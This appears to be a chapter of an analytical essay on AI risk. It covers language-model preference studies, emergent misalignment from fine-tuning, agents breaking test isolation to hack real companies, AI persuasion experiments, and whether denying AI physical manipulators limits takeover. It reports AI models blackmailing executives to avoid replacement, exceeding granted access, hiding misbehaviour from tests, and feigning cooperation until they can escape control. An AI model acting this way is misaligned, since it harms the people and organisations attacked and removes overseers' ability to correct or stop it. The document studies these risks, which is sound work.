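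Hanson also argues that human values have changed greatly over history and will keep changing, so our descendants may be very different from us even without AI. Carlsmith replies that if our descendants' values would horrify us even after careful thought, we have reason to worry about them too, and that this doesn't make alien AIs any safer. But he admits he is uneasy about trying to control what future people care about, and he thinks the same unease is appropriate when the minds are artificial.

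One reader took a different reason for calm from Hanson, which is that AIs may not unite against humans. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else in a fight, but they don't try because they don't think of themselves as a group with common interests. An AI that tried to recruit others for a plot would also risk exposure each time it asked. Another reader thought that this lack of unity would make little difference to us unless many of the AIs were reliably on our side.

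### What current models seem to want

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values in 23 language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes. They used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with one ranking. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome a spread of possible values instead of a single value. If two outcomes have average values μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the chance that the model picks the first is

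Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, this is Φ(1), so the model should pick the first outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

The larger the model, the better a single ranking of options explained its choices. Smaller models often had circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three options. On open-ended questions, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

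Some of the rankings were disturbing. The researchers compared different numbers of lives and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less willing to have their preferences changed in future, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes. But larger models generally disliked gaining power by force.

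Most of these motives are recognisably human. People favour some nationalities over others and look after themselves, and GPT-4o discounted future money along the same kind of curve as humans. Its ranking of countries is stranger, since it valued American lives less than Chinese ones and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones.

We shouldn't take the exact figures too seriously. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices during different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. Across more than 1.2 million decisions, the broad order of the models' preferences mostly held, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A change of that size would turn GPT-4o's ten American lives into four or twenty-five. If a person valued lives this differently in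 a school essay and a Reddit post, they would seem not to have thought much about the question.

A model can also rank outcomes consistently without being motivated to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, worked out which outcomes seven models preferred, then asked each model to write a competition entry, such as an essay or a grant proposal. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won, sometimes one it had ranked highly and sometimes one it had ranked low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which prize was on offer.

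Work done for the preferred prize won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged a model to do well, its work won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could improve and the judges could tell. The models showed no sign of being devoted to the things they ranked highly, as Oskar is to counting sand. They did do worse work when the prize would fund something plainly harmful, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated prize. The values that affected their work seem to have been the ones developers trained into them.

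Models seem to have preferences about how they spend their time. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then start work on them. In one experiment, models chose between doing a set number of items and doing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically and converting numbers into Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors and crossword clues. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, even when the tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of writing. This aversion was stronger in more capable models.

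The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome to the person asking. They wrote 400 essays on topics of their choice, and another model labelled 336 of them "contemplative". Given a computer and free time, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

A thoughtful but shy graduate student might spend an afternoon this way. Other preferences, such as a dislike of real estate tasks, are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that models, much like individual people, have "private" preferences that neither directly serve human aims nor threaten them. But they didn't give humans the same choices, so they can't say how unusual these preferences are.

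They also found fewer circular preferences in more capable models, as Mazeika and colleagues had. The trend was fairly strong for the questions they used, but for tasks drawn from people's jobs it was no longer clear once they left out models that strongly favoured one position in the list of options.

### How a narrow lesson can change a model's character

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a little extra training can change a model's behavior well beyond the task it was trained on. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to write code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models then gave toxic and harmful responses to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it didn't appear when the researchers trained models on secure code.

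*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. One explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about who wrote them. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious, so the model starts to act like a malicious person in general. Writing the same code to teach students doesn't suggest malice.

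The 2026 paper supports this with an experiment on the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers found a pattern in the original model that four unrelated kinds of bad training all used, and they linked it to the sort of character the model takes on. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model with no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

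*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked inside four other models and found that bad training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters that users ask models to play to get them to ignore their rules. Strengthening individual features could make a well-behaved model misbehave in up to 62 per cent of cases.

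So the resulting character is human enough, since fiction is full of sarcastic manipulators. But the way the model acquires it is alien, because a programmer whose boss told him to write insecure code wouldn't normally become cruel to strangers as a result. Someone who expected the model to react like that programmer would badly misjudge what the training had done.

Tests may not reveal the change, either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misbehaviour is broad but shows up much more on some questions than on others. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that, in experiments, further training on harmless examples hid the problem from general tests, but questions resembling the original bad training still brought it out. A tester who didn't know about that training might well miss the problem, just as the pharmacy staff would miss the seven-letter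 drive until somebody switched drugs.

Researchers have not settled why any of this happens, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which lists rival explanations based on hidden personas, the intentions that the examples imply and the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations that rely only on looking inside models, and asks whether the original model already treats bad code and general malice as similar. If so, the leap from one to the other surprises us only because we see them as different.

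### When an AI resists replacement

Also in 2025, Anthropic tested models in the role of office agents that learned the company they worked for planned to replace them. Some tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Most people can understand wanting to keep a job, even if they wouldn't resort to blackmail.

That doesn't make the underlying goal human, because instrumental convergence would give a sand-counter a reason to avoid replacement too. Carlsmith listed several motives that might explain the deception and resistance to shutdown that researchers had seen by late 2025. A model might be trying to help people, prevent harm or finish its task, or it might be playing a character or valuing survival for its own sake. He thought most cases involved goals people could readily understand, and he hadn't seen a worrying case in which an AI went rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal. He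 added that this could change fast.

Testers could distinguish some of these motives by changing the scenario so that the agent learns its successor will do the same job equally well. An agent that only wants the job done should then have no objection to being replaced, so if it still attempts blackmail, it probably wants something else.

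## List the ways the AI can act without a body

An AI can do harm only with the means it has, whatever its goals. Most AI systems have no robots or laboratories, but they can act through software and networks, through people, and through institutions such as companies and banks.

To list the ways an AI can act without a body, we can imagine a remote worker who has the AI's skills, accounts and spending limits, wants to cause trouble and acts only through his computer. Carrier's test for Siri used an army of hackers in much the same way. The worker uses his body only to type, and nobody would find him less worrying because he has no machine to act physically for him. For each thing he could do, we write down what would get in his way and who would notice.

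For the AI that orders supplies for the hospital pharmacy, the list might start like this:

| Channel | What it could achieve | What limits it | How its use would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and networks | Alter the stock records, or get from the ordering software into other hospital systems | Its account opens only the ordering software | Log-ins where it has no business, or unusual amounts of data leaving the hospital |
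| People | Talk a nurse into accepting a substitute drug, pay a courier, or write to a supplier as if it were the head pharmacist | The supplier can phone the head pharmacist | Somebody mentions a message that the head pharmacist never sent |
| Institutions | Place orders that the hospital has to pay for | Orders over $500 need a signature | Twenty invoices for $499 |

The list should also cover what the AI could obtain. The pharmacy AI may have no payment card today, but it could use its email account to ask a helpful clerk for the card number.

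### Software and networks

An AI that can run programs and access a network can copy, change or delete data, and so disrupt anything that depends on it. The obvious precaution of keeping the AI off the internet failed at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI (2026) reported on a test of how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could break into computer systems. The models worked in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but they found a way onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions to the test, and they took solutions from its production database. OpenAI's early conclusion was that the models had gone to extreme lengths for the rather narrow goal of doing well on the test.

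Outside investigators later found that far more agents had taken part than people first thought. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

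These agents gained an internet connection that nobody had given them. Their goal, a good score, was harmless in itself. A human contractor who wanted that score just as much would probably have considered the risk of going to prison for breaking into companies.

But OpenAI had asked the models to hack, made them less likely to refuse such tasks, and switched off the classifiers that stop its public products from doing high-risk cyber work. So the incident shows what these models could do without their usual safeguards, but it is little evidence of how often they would do it with the safeguards on. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the models wanted power for its own sake.

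After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cyber tests and found three incidents in which, it said, its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations (Fortune, 2026). Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* adds that three different models were responsible, and that each wrongly assumed it was still in a simulation.

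An actor who fires a loaded gun, thinking it's a prop, doesn't want to kill anyone, but the bullet does the same damage. Here, the safeguard separating the exercise from the real internet failed. We can learn little from a mistake like this about whether a model would knowingly attack a real company, but it does show that an AI can be dangerous because of what it believes, even if we don't object to its goals.

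The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month, while testing agents on cyber challenges. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI tested seven models, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. The other five models took none. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 may have kept deceiving a real person, although nobody had specifically told it to deceive anyone.

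AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safety filters, so the agents didn't break out of anything. Their attempts also failed, and AISI knows of no harm that resulted, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but that figure is not an estimate of how often a hospital's AI would attack strangers. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* points out that neither of the two models is on sale in the form that AISI tested.

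All these incidents left traces, but people acted on some much sooner than others. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the activity on their own systems. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. They decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed until July, when its reviewers found all three of the company's incidents within about two days of starting to look.

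A hospital that logs what its AI does also needs someone to read the logs, and that person has to be able to stop the AI without first persuading anyone that its behavior matters.

### People

An AI without hands can borrow somebody else's. It can persuade people, pay them, or pretend to be someone they already obey.

The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), for which researchers at AISI and Oxford ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

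Ordinary members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 points more than the neutral chat did, and elite debaters shifted them by 8.3 points more. The debaters included four world champions, and they had picked the topics themselves and spent about eight hours each preparing. The AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. The researchers then gave debaters two four-hour sessions to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still won by 4.1 points.

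The AI won largely because it was fast. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, it tied almost exactly with the coached debaters.

The difference in speed also made it hard to compare the pharmacist and the AI fairly. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided the same problem by slowing the AI down, and it was then no more persuasive than a well-trained human, as we would expect from the parity argument. Their result also suggests an easy precaution unrelated to robot arms, which is to limit how much and how quickly an AI can write.

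The AI used its speed to make more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. Participants were largely unable to tell when their partner was wrong. A hospital therefore can't rely on the nurse to notice that the AI has misled her, and someone else has to check what it told her.

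In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's effect on opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, and its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI may struggle to reach the people it wants to persuade, or to hold their attention for a quarter of an hour. Someone who agrees to give Save the Children an extra 21 pence might also refuse a more serious request, such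 as unlocking the morphine cupboard.

An AI that wants a nurse to open a cupboard needs her to do it only once, so it doesn't matter if she later changes her mind. If the AI can write to every nurse in the country, it needs to persuade only one. But the more people it asks, the more likely it is that one of them will report it.

An AI that can pay people has less need to persuade them. A courier will deliver a parcel for the usual fee without agreeing with the customer's goals, and is unlikely to check whether the customer is human. Reports in 2026 described online marketplaces where software agents hire people to run physical errands, but it is unclear how much real work passes through them. The number of completed paid jobs is a better measure than the number of people offering their services, because thousands may sign up without an agent ever hiring one. Even when a job is completed,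 a human may have chosen it and used the software only to book it. If these marketplaces failed, an AI with a payment card and an email account could still hire an ordinary courier firm.

The AI's ability to pay people depends mostly on its access to money. Payment leaves better evidence than persuasion, because the bank has a record and the courier remembers the address.

Impersonation can work on people who would resist both argument and payment. For example, a supplier might ship drugs because the head pharmacist seems to have requested them by email. The supplier would expose the trick by calling her on a number it already had, rather than one given in the email.

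### Institutions

An AI that is authorized to place orders can direct a lot of physical work by people who have never heard of it. For example, when a hospital lets its pharmacy AI order supplies, a contract obliges the supplier to fill those orders, and a warehouse worker packs the boxes. The AI doesn't have to persuade the worker, pay him or pretend to be anyone.

Money and contracts could also help an AI escape its owner's control. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky describes how a group of hostile AIs might recruit human allies, give them valuable inventions and have them rent servers and property. The humans would own everything on paper, so the authorities would find it hard to see what was going on. Or the AIs might stay on a company's servers and pretend to work hard for it. These scenarios are speculative, as Karnofsky acknowledges.

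Rowan Callahan argues in *Why AGI Will Not directly lead to the destruction…* (2023) that an AI would find it much harder than this to get started. It would at first have to get its money by winning converts or by running phone and email scams, which people would learn to recognise as they have with spam. The people most able to help with a complicated project would distrust a stranger, and groups that do effective research together for years are rare and expensive even when everyone is human.

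He is probably right that building an organisation from nothing is hard. But the pharmacy AI doesn't have to, because it already works for a hospital with staff, suppliers and a bank account. The danger of an AI acting through institutions depends much more on how much authority people give it than on its charm.

Spending limits, required signatures and identity checks at banks restrict that authority. Institutions also keep records of nearly everything, but an AI misusing its authority produces the same kind of records as one using it properly. Each of the seven-letter AI's orders for heparin was within its spending limit, so an auditor who checked only whether the AI had permission would have approved them all. To catch the problem, the auditor would have to compare the orders with what the patients needed.

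### Whether intelligence without a body gives an AI power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the word "superintelligence" confuses people. They propose splitting intelligence into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). By power they mean the ability to change one's environment, which is close to what we call means of action. They think power is what matters, and they expect people and organisations to keep most of it. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

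The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives a reason to distinguish intelligence from power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He was told that if intelligence were the ability to achieve your goals in many areas, Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel grants that they are clever and competent, but says they aren't what people have in mind when they talk about superintelligence.

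*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that powerful people hire physicists because power requires intelligence as well as courage and goals. According to the paper, a computer doesn't need courage, people will give it goals, and it can hire humans and other AIs.

That overlooks the fact that presidents can hire physicists only because they have an office, a budget and a legal system that enforces contracts. A very clever AI has none of these until somebody gives them to it or it takes them. This seems to me the best argument on Narayanan and Kapoor's side, though it gets weaker each time a company gives an AI a budget.

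Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. Their critic replies by citing the history of chess. After losing to a computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted human-computer teams and argued for years that these could beat the best computer playing alone. The critic says that by about 2013 the human had nothing left to contribute. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the point about chess, where speed matters a lot. But they think that in many other areas chance limits how well anyone can do, and that humans are already close to the limit.

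The essay's predictions have turned out to be wrong in some areas. The reply gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where human methods were stuck at about 40 per cent accuracy until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90. It also counts the predictions about persuasion among those that have failed or soon will. Hackenburg and colleagues' results support this for text conversations about policy, since the debaters were far from the limit of persuasiveness. The results don't show whether an AI is better than a con man at getting people to act against their own interests.

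Callahan thinks a superintelligence without a body would be helpless however much it knew, because power comes from threats of violence in the real world. He compares it to a man chained to a pole while flesh-eating beetles crawl up his legs. The man knows everything about the beetles, including which spray would stop them, but his hands are tied and he dies.

He then imagines an AI as clever as the whole Manhattan Project, with supercomputers and an internet connection, that wants to kill as many people as possible. He puts its chance of killing or controlling everyone at one in a million at most. He argues that hacking into nuclear weapons wouldn't work, since NATO has probably wanted to disable other countries' arsenals that way for sixty years and would still need a spy on the inside. Making a new virus would take experiments, money and professional contacts. And the AI couldn't learn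 to manipulate people quickly, because it would have to wait for them to respond.

The point about NATO is decent evidence about nuclear weapons but weaker evidence about hospitals, because governments guard nuclear weapons better than almost anything else. The point about manipulation assumes that the AI learns from one person at a time, but hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and a developer could train a model on many of those conversations at once. As with Carrier's 10⁻²⁰, the reasons are much more convincing than the number.

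Callahan also sets a very high threshold by asking whether AI would directly kill more than 5 per cent of humanity. An AI could ruin many lives without killing that many people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no bodies and threatened nobody with violence, yet they took what they were looking for from another company's database. This is a counterexample if Callahan is claiming that power always comes from violence, but not if he means only that an AI would find it very hard to kill hundreds of millions of people using only computers.

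In the *Transcript* of Yudkowsky's 2023 question session, a listener raised a similar objection. The listener asked how an AI could use our atoms with nobody to act for it in the physical world, when even Yudkowsky's own disaster story relied on humans to make the virus. Yudkowsky replied that the easiest way to start would be to get humans to do things, and that plenty would be glad to help. They would build tiny factories to the AI's design, and nobody would have to tell the world while this was going on. Once the factories were built, the AI wouldn't need the humans.

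One of the hosts asked whether that depended on advances in robotics. Yudkowsky said it depended only on the AI being clever enough to invent the technology itself. Humans got far ahead of chimpanzees by inventing new things, not by making better use of grass and trees.

This answers the objection about hands, because the man at the pole would have been fine if he could have hired someone to spray the beetles. It doesn't answer Callahan's other objection, that inventing things takes experiments. The Manhattan Project's scientists had theories as good as anyone's, and their tests still surprised them. Many physicists today are waiting for equipment rather than ideas. If an AI has to build a hundred factories that don't work before it builds one that does, it will need a lot of helpers, money and time, and someone may start to wonder what the factories are for.

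AlphaFold supports Yudkowsky's view because it replaced a great deal of laboratory work with computation. But it learned from protein structures that people had spent decades measuring. So thinking can replace some experiments, particularly where humans have already done many of them, but nobody knows how many more it could replace. Someone who expects it to replace most of them will probably side with Yudkowsky over Callahan.

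Karnofsky's argument mostly avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on AIs being cleverer than humans. He supposes that around 2036 a company trains the first AI able to do whatever a person working remotely could do. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he calculates that the company could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

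Karnofsky asks how we would feel about an equally large population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most of us would worry, and knowing that they couldn't reach us in person wouldn't reassure us much. This is the parity argument again, but he uses it to frighten people rather than calm them.

We could switch off the computers running the AIs, which we couldn't do to people on another planet. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects them to behave well until they had somewhere safe to run, as rebels usually avoid fighting until they think they can win. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively objects that his story leaves out international politics and the general messiness of the world. This is a fair complaint, since a government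 that noticed a foreign company running several hundred million artificial scientists would probably object.

Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs all want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it. The July incident slightly supports the assumption that they would work together, since about 1,200 agents contacted one another even though their developers had tried to keep them apart. But the agents had an obvious reason to cooperate because they had all been given similar tests, and none of them was trying to overthrow anyone.

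Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both think AIs would eventually use machines. Karnofsky's AIs set up factories to make robots and military equipment, and Yudkowsky's stop relying on humans because humans are so slow. So they agree with Callahan that killing or overpowering everyone takes physical force. They disagree with him about whether an AI that starts with only an internet connection could get people to supply that force.

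## Decide whether to withhold physical manipulators

If an AI needs physical force to overpower people, withholding machines from it seems sensible. This is step 5 of the claim, and researchers have recommended it since at least 2011. How much safer it makes us depends mostly on whether people would do the physical work for the AI instead.

### The case for withholding them

Researchers at Oxford made the case for withholding manipulators in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* and, at greater length, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011). They imagined a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and they wanted to keep it isolated, with no manipulators and, ideally, little or no control over anything with moving parts, so that it could never build up a manufacturing base.

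The Oxford researchers worried about letting an AI manufacture things because manufacturing multiplies what a system can do. With one robot arm and some scrap metal, an AI might build a second arm, then tools, then something its owners had never thought to guard against. The researchers thought such an AI would have countless clever ways to escape, and that closing these off was worth doing even if other ways stayed open.

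They also preferred crude barriers to sophisticated ones. A superintelligence might hack an advanced electronic lock, but it can't break down a wall if it has no limbs. For developers who were still nervous, they suggested a concrete bunker and a ring of explosives, with someone ready and willing to set them off. Crude barriers suit an AI with alien motivations because an engineer can inspect a wall without knowing anything about the AI's mind.

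They warned that a boxed superintelligence would still be unsafe because it could persuade the people who talked to it. They also thought developers already knew roughly how to confine a system physically, and that research on the system's motives would achieve more than further research on confinement.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argued that an AI still needed people to keep its computers running. Those computers need electricity and spare parts, and Lee wrote that few if any robots were nimble enough to fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. He concluded that people should keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, and that trying to prevent anyone from ever creating a hostile AI was the wrong response.

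In the comments on his article, Lee discussed Karnofsky's story about AIs that earn money online and eventually build an army. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. To build a factory for killer robots almost anywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory's workers would figure out what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a deserted Pacific island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops around the world could make rifles, but a global war also requires heavy equipment. Lee admitted that a superintelligence might think of something he couldn't.

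One reader suggested that an AI without physical manipulators could use systems people already trust. Workers in an Amazon warehouse pack whatever the computer lists, so an AI that took over the computer could ship anything to anyone. It could then telephone gullible recipients and persuade them to assemble a swarm of toy drones. Lee liked the example but had trouble seeing how toy drones could lead to ruling the world. That doubt is reasonable, but an AI that could misdirect a warehouse's deliveries would still be a serious problem for a hospital that relied on them.

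Lee added in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Understanding AI, that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies have. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but neither gained much political power, because their ideas were useless without the vast resources that governments put behind them. Neither seems to have tried to take over, so their example is weak evidence about an AI that would try.

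In *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, Butler (2025) calls for an international treaty that would forbid AI to have a robot body, to operate aircraft, ships or military vehicles, or to run infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and nuclear facilities. Driverless cars and the stationary robots that assemble cars would come under new rules. His main fear is that an AI with a body could replicate in a way nobody could stop.

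Butler was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and he thinks the scenario depends on an uncontrolled population of robots. But in its bad ending, as Prospect summarises it, the AI first kills most people with a bioweapon and then uses armed drones against the survivors. If people had withheld the drones, more of the survivors might have lived, but the bioweapon would still have killed most people. So it matters whether Butler's treaty covers laboratories. His list doesn't mention them, although his rule on stationary robots might cover automated ones.

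RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, published a study in 2025 of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered germs or malicious geoengineering, which means altering the climate to do harm. One of the researchers wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more tangible concerns than AI doom. According to The Sociable, the researchers concluded that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could still cause great devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make the decisions.

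None of those conditions requires a robot body. A missile, for example, needs no robot to move it, and the danger depends on who or what can launch it.

### What counts as a manipulator

Taken literally, the term "physical manipulator" covers even an office printer, which nobody wants to ban, but leaves out email, which an AI could use to have a courier deliver a parcel.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for robot safety, draw a similar boundary. They define physical AI as AI that acts directly on the physical world, controls at least one moving part and has some autonomy. They exclude systems that act through people. By this definition, the AI that orders supplies for the hospital pharmacy isn't physical AI when it emails a supplier for morphine, but it would be if it could unlock the morphine cupboard.

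To decide which devices matter, we can imagine that the software sends each device the worst command it will accept, and nobody intervenes until the device has finished. We should also ask whether the device could help make or repair other machines, since that was the Oxford researchers' concern.

| Device | Worst result before anyone intervenes | Use in making or repairing machines |
|---|---|---|
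| Robot arm bolted to a bench | It injures somebody within reach | Considerable, if someone keeps bringing it parts |
| Car or lorry | It drives into a crowd | It can carry parts |
| Drone | It hits an aircraft or drops something dangerous | Very little |
| 3D printer | It makes part of a weapon | It can make parts for other machines |
| Automated laboratory | It makes and releases a poison or a germ | Little for ordinary machines, but perhaps a lot for biological ones |
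| Grid controls | They cut off a city's electricity, including its hospitals | None |
| Humanoid robot | It injures someone, or takes a key and opens a door | Potentially more than any of the others |

An AI could do the most damage with one command through the laboratory or the grid controls, although they look least like a body. Somebody who counted only robotic hands as manipulators would take away the pharmacy's shelf-picking robot but leave the AI connected to the grid.

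Sometimes the worst command is a nonviolent one. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. Existing robot safety standards deal with harm on impact, so they would not cover a resulting injury, because the robot hits nobody.

The risk also depends on how many devices run the same software. Police can handle one hijacked delivery van, but if a company sends the same software to 50,000 vans, one mistake in it can affect them all. We should therefore consider what would happen if every copy of the device received the worst command at once.

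### Whether people would do the work instead

Suppose that an AI is trying to cause some disaster. It can work through machines it controls, through software or through people. To use invented numbers, suppose that these routes succeed with chances of 2, 3 and 5 per cent, and that success or failure on one route tells us nothing about the others. The AI fails only if all three routes fail, so its chance of success is

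1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 0.097, or 9.7 per cent.

If we take away its machines, the chance falls to

1 − (0.97 × 0.95) = 0.079, or 7.9 per cent.

Withholding manipulators has removed less than a fifth of the danger, so someone paying for the precaution might reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

Now suppose that every route to disaster has to end in a physical step, such as opening a valve, that only a machine can perform. Without a machine, the AI can't open the valve, even if it can break into any computer and persuade anyone. Withholding manipulators then reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

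Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the software and human routes both need a person to open the valve, and an AI without machines has a one in ten chance of finding one who will. The remaining danger is a tenth of 7.9 per cent, or about 0.8 per cent. So the value of the precaution depends far more on the chance of finding that person than on the original 2 per cent for machines.

Assuming that the routes are independent overstates the benefit of withholding robots. An AI clever enough to succeed with robots would probably also be good at hiring people. If the robots succeeded only in cases where hired people would have succeeded too, the total danger would have been 7.9 per cent from the start, and withholding the robots would not have reduced it. An AI that lost its robots might also put more effort into persuading people.

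Whether people will carry out a physical task for an AI depends on how much they have to understand to do it. A courier can deliver a box without knowing what it contains. A chemist who makes a new compound by hand has to read the recipe, and she may recognise it as a nerve agent and refuse. If an automated laboratory takes her place, nobody needs to read the recipe. Withholding the laboratory from the AI removes much more danger than withholding a delivery robot, because the AI could use a courier instead of the robot but would have trouble getting a chemist to do the laboratory's work.

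This is also partly why Lee's argument is strongest when the disaster is extinction. If everyone is dead, nobody can repair the power lines, so an AI that needs to keep running can't rely on people for repairs. The sand-counter would need electricity for as long as it counted. But an AI that wanted to do one thing once and didn't care what happened to it afterwards could manage without repairs, as could an AI that wrongly thought its computers would keep working.

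### How long AI will need human hands

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee and Ajeya Cotra of METR debated how soon AI might become what Cotra calls self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems have enough robots, mines, factories and power stations to keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thought this would more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

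Cotra and Lee disagreed partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly software, as it was with self-driving cars. Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, so if the software improved enough, there would be robots to run it on. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. It also heals from cuts, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory.

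Lee's favourite evidence is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. After visiting one of the company's sites six years before the debate, he thought such robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects repairs and thin profits were to blame.

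He expects something similar elsewhere. Machines will do 95 or 99 per cent of a job, and companies will hire people for the rest because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Those people will also have to be on site. If a mine in Chile needs a human for 1 per cent of its work, somebody has to be there when that work comes up.

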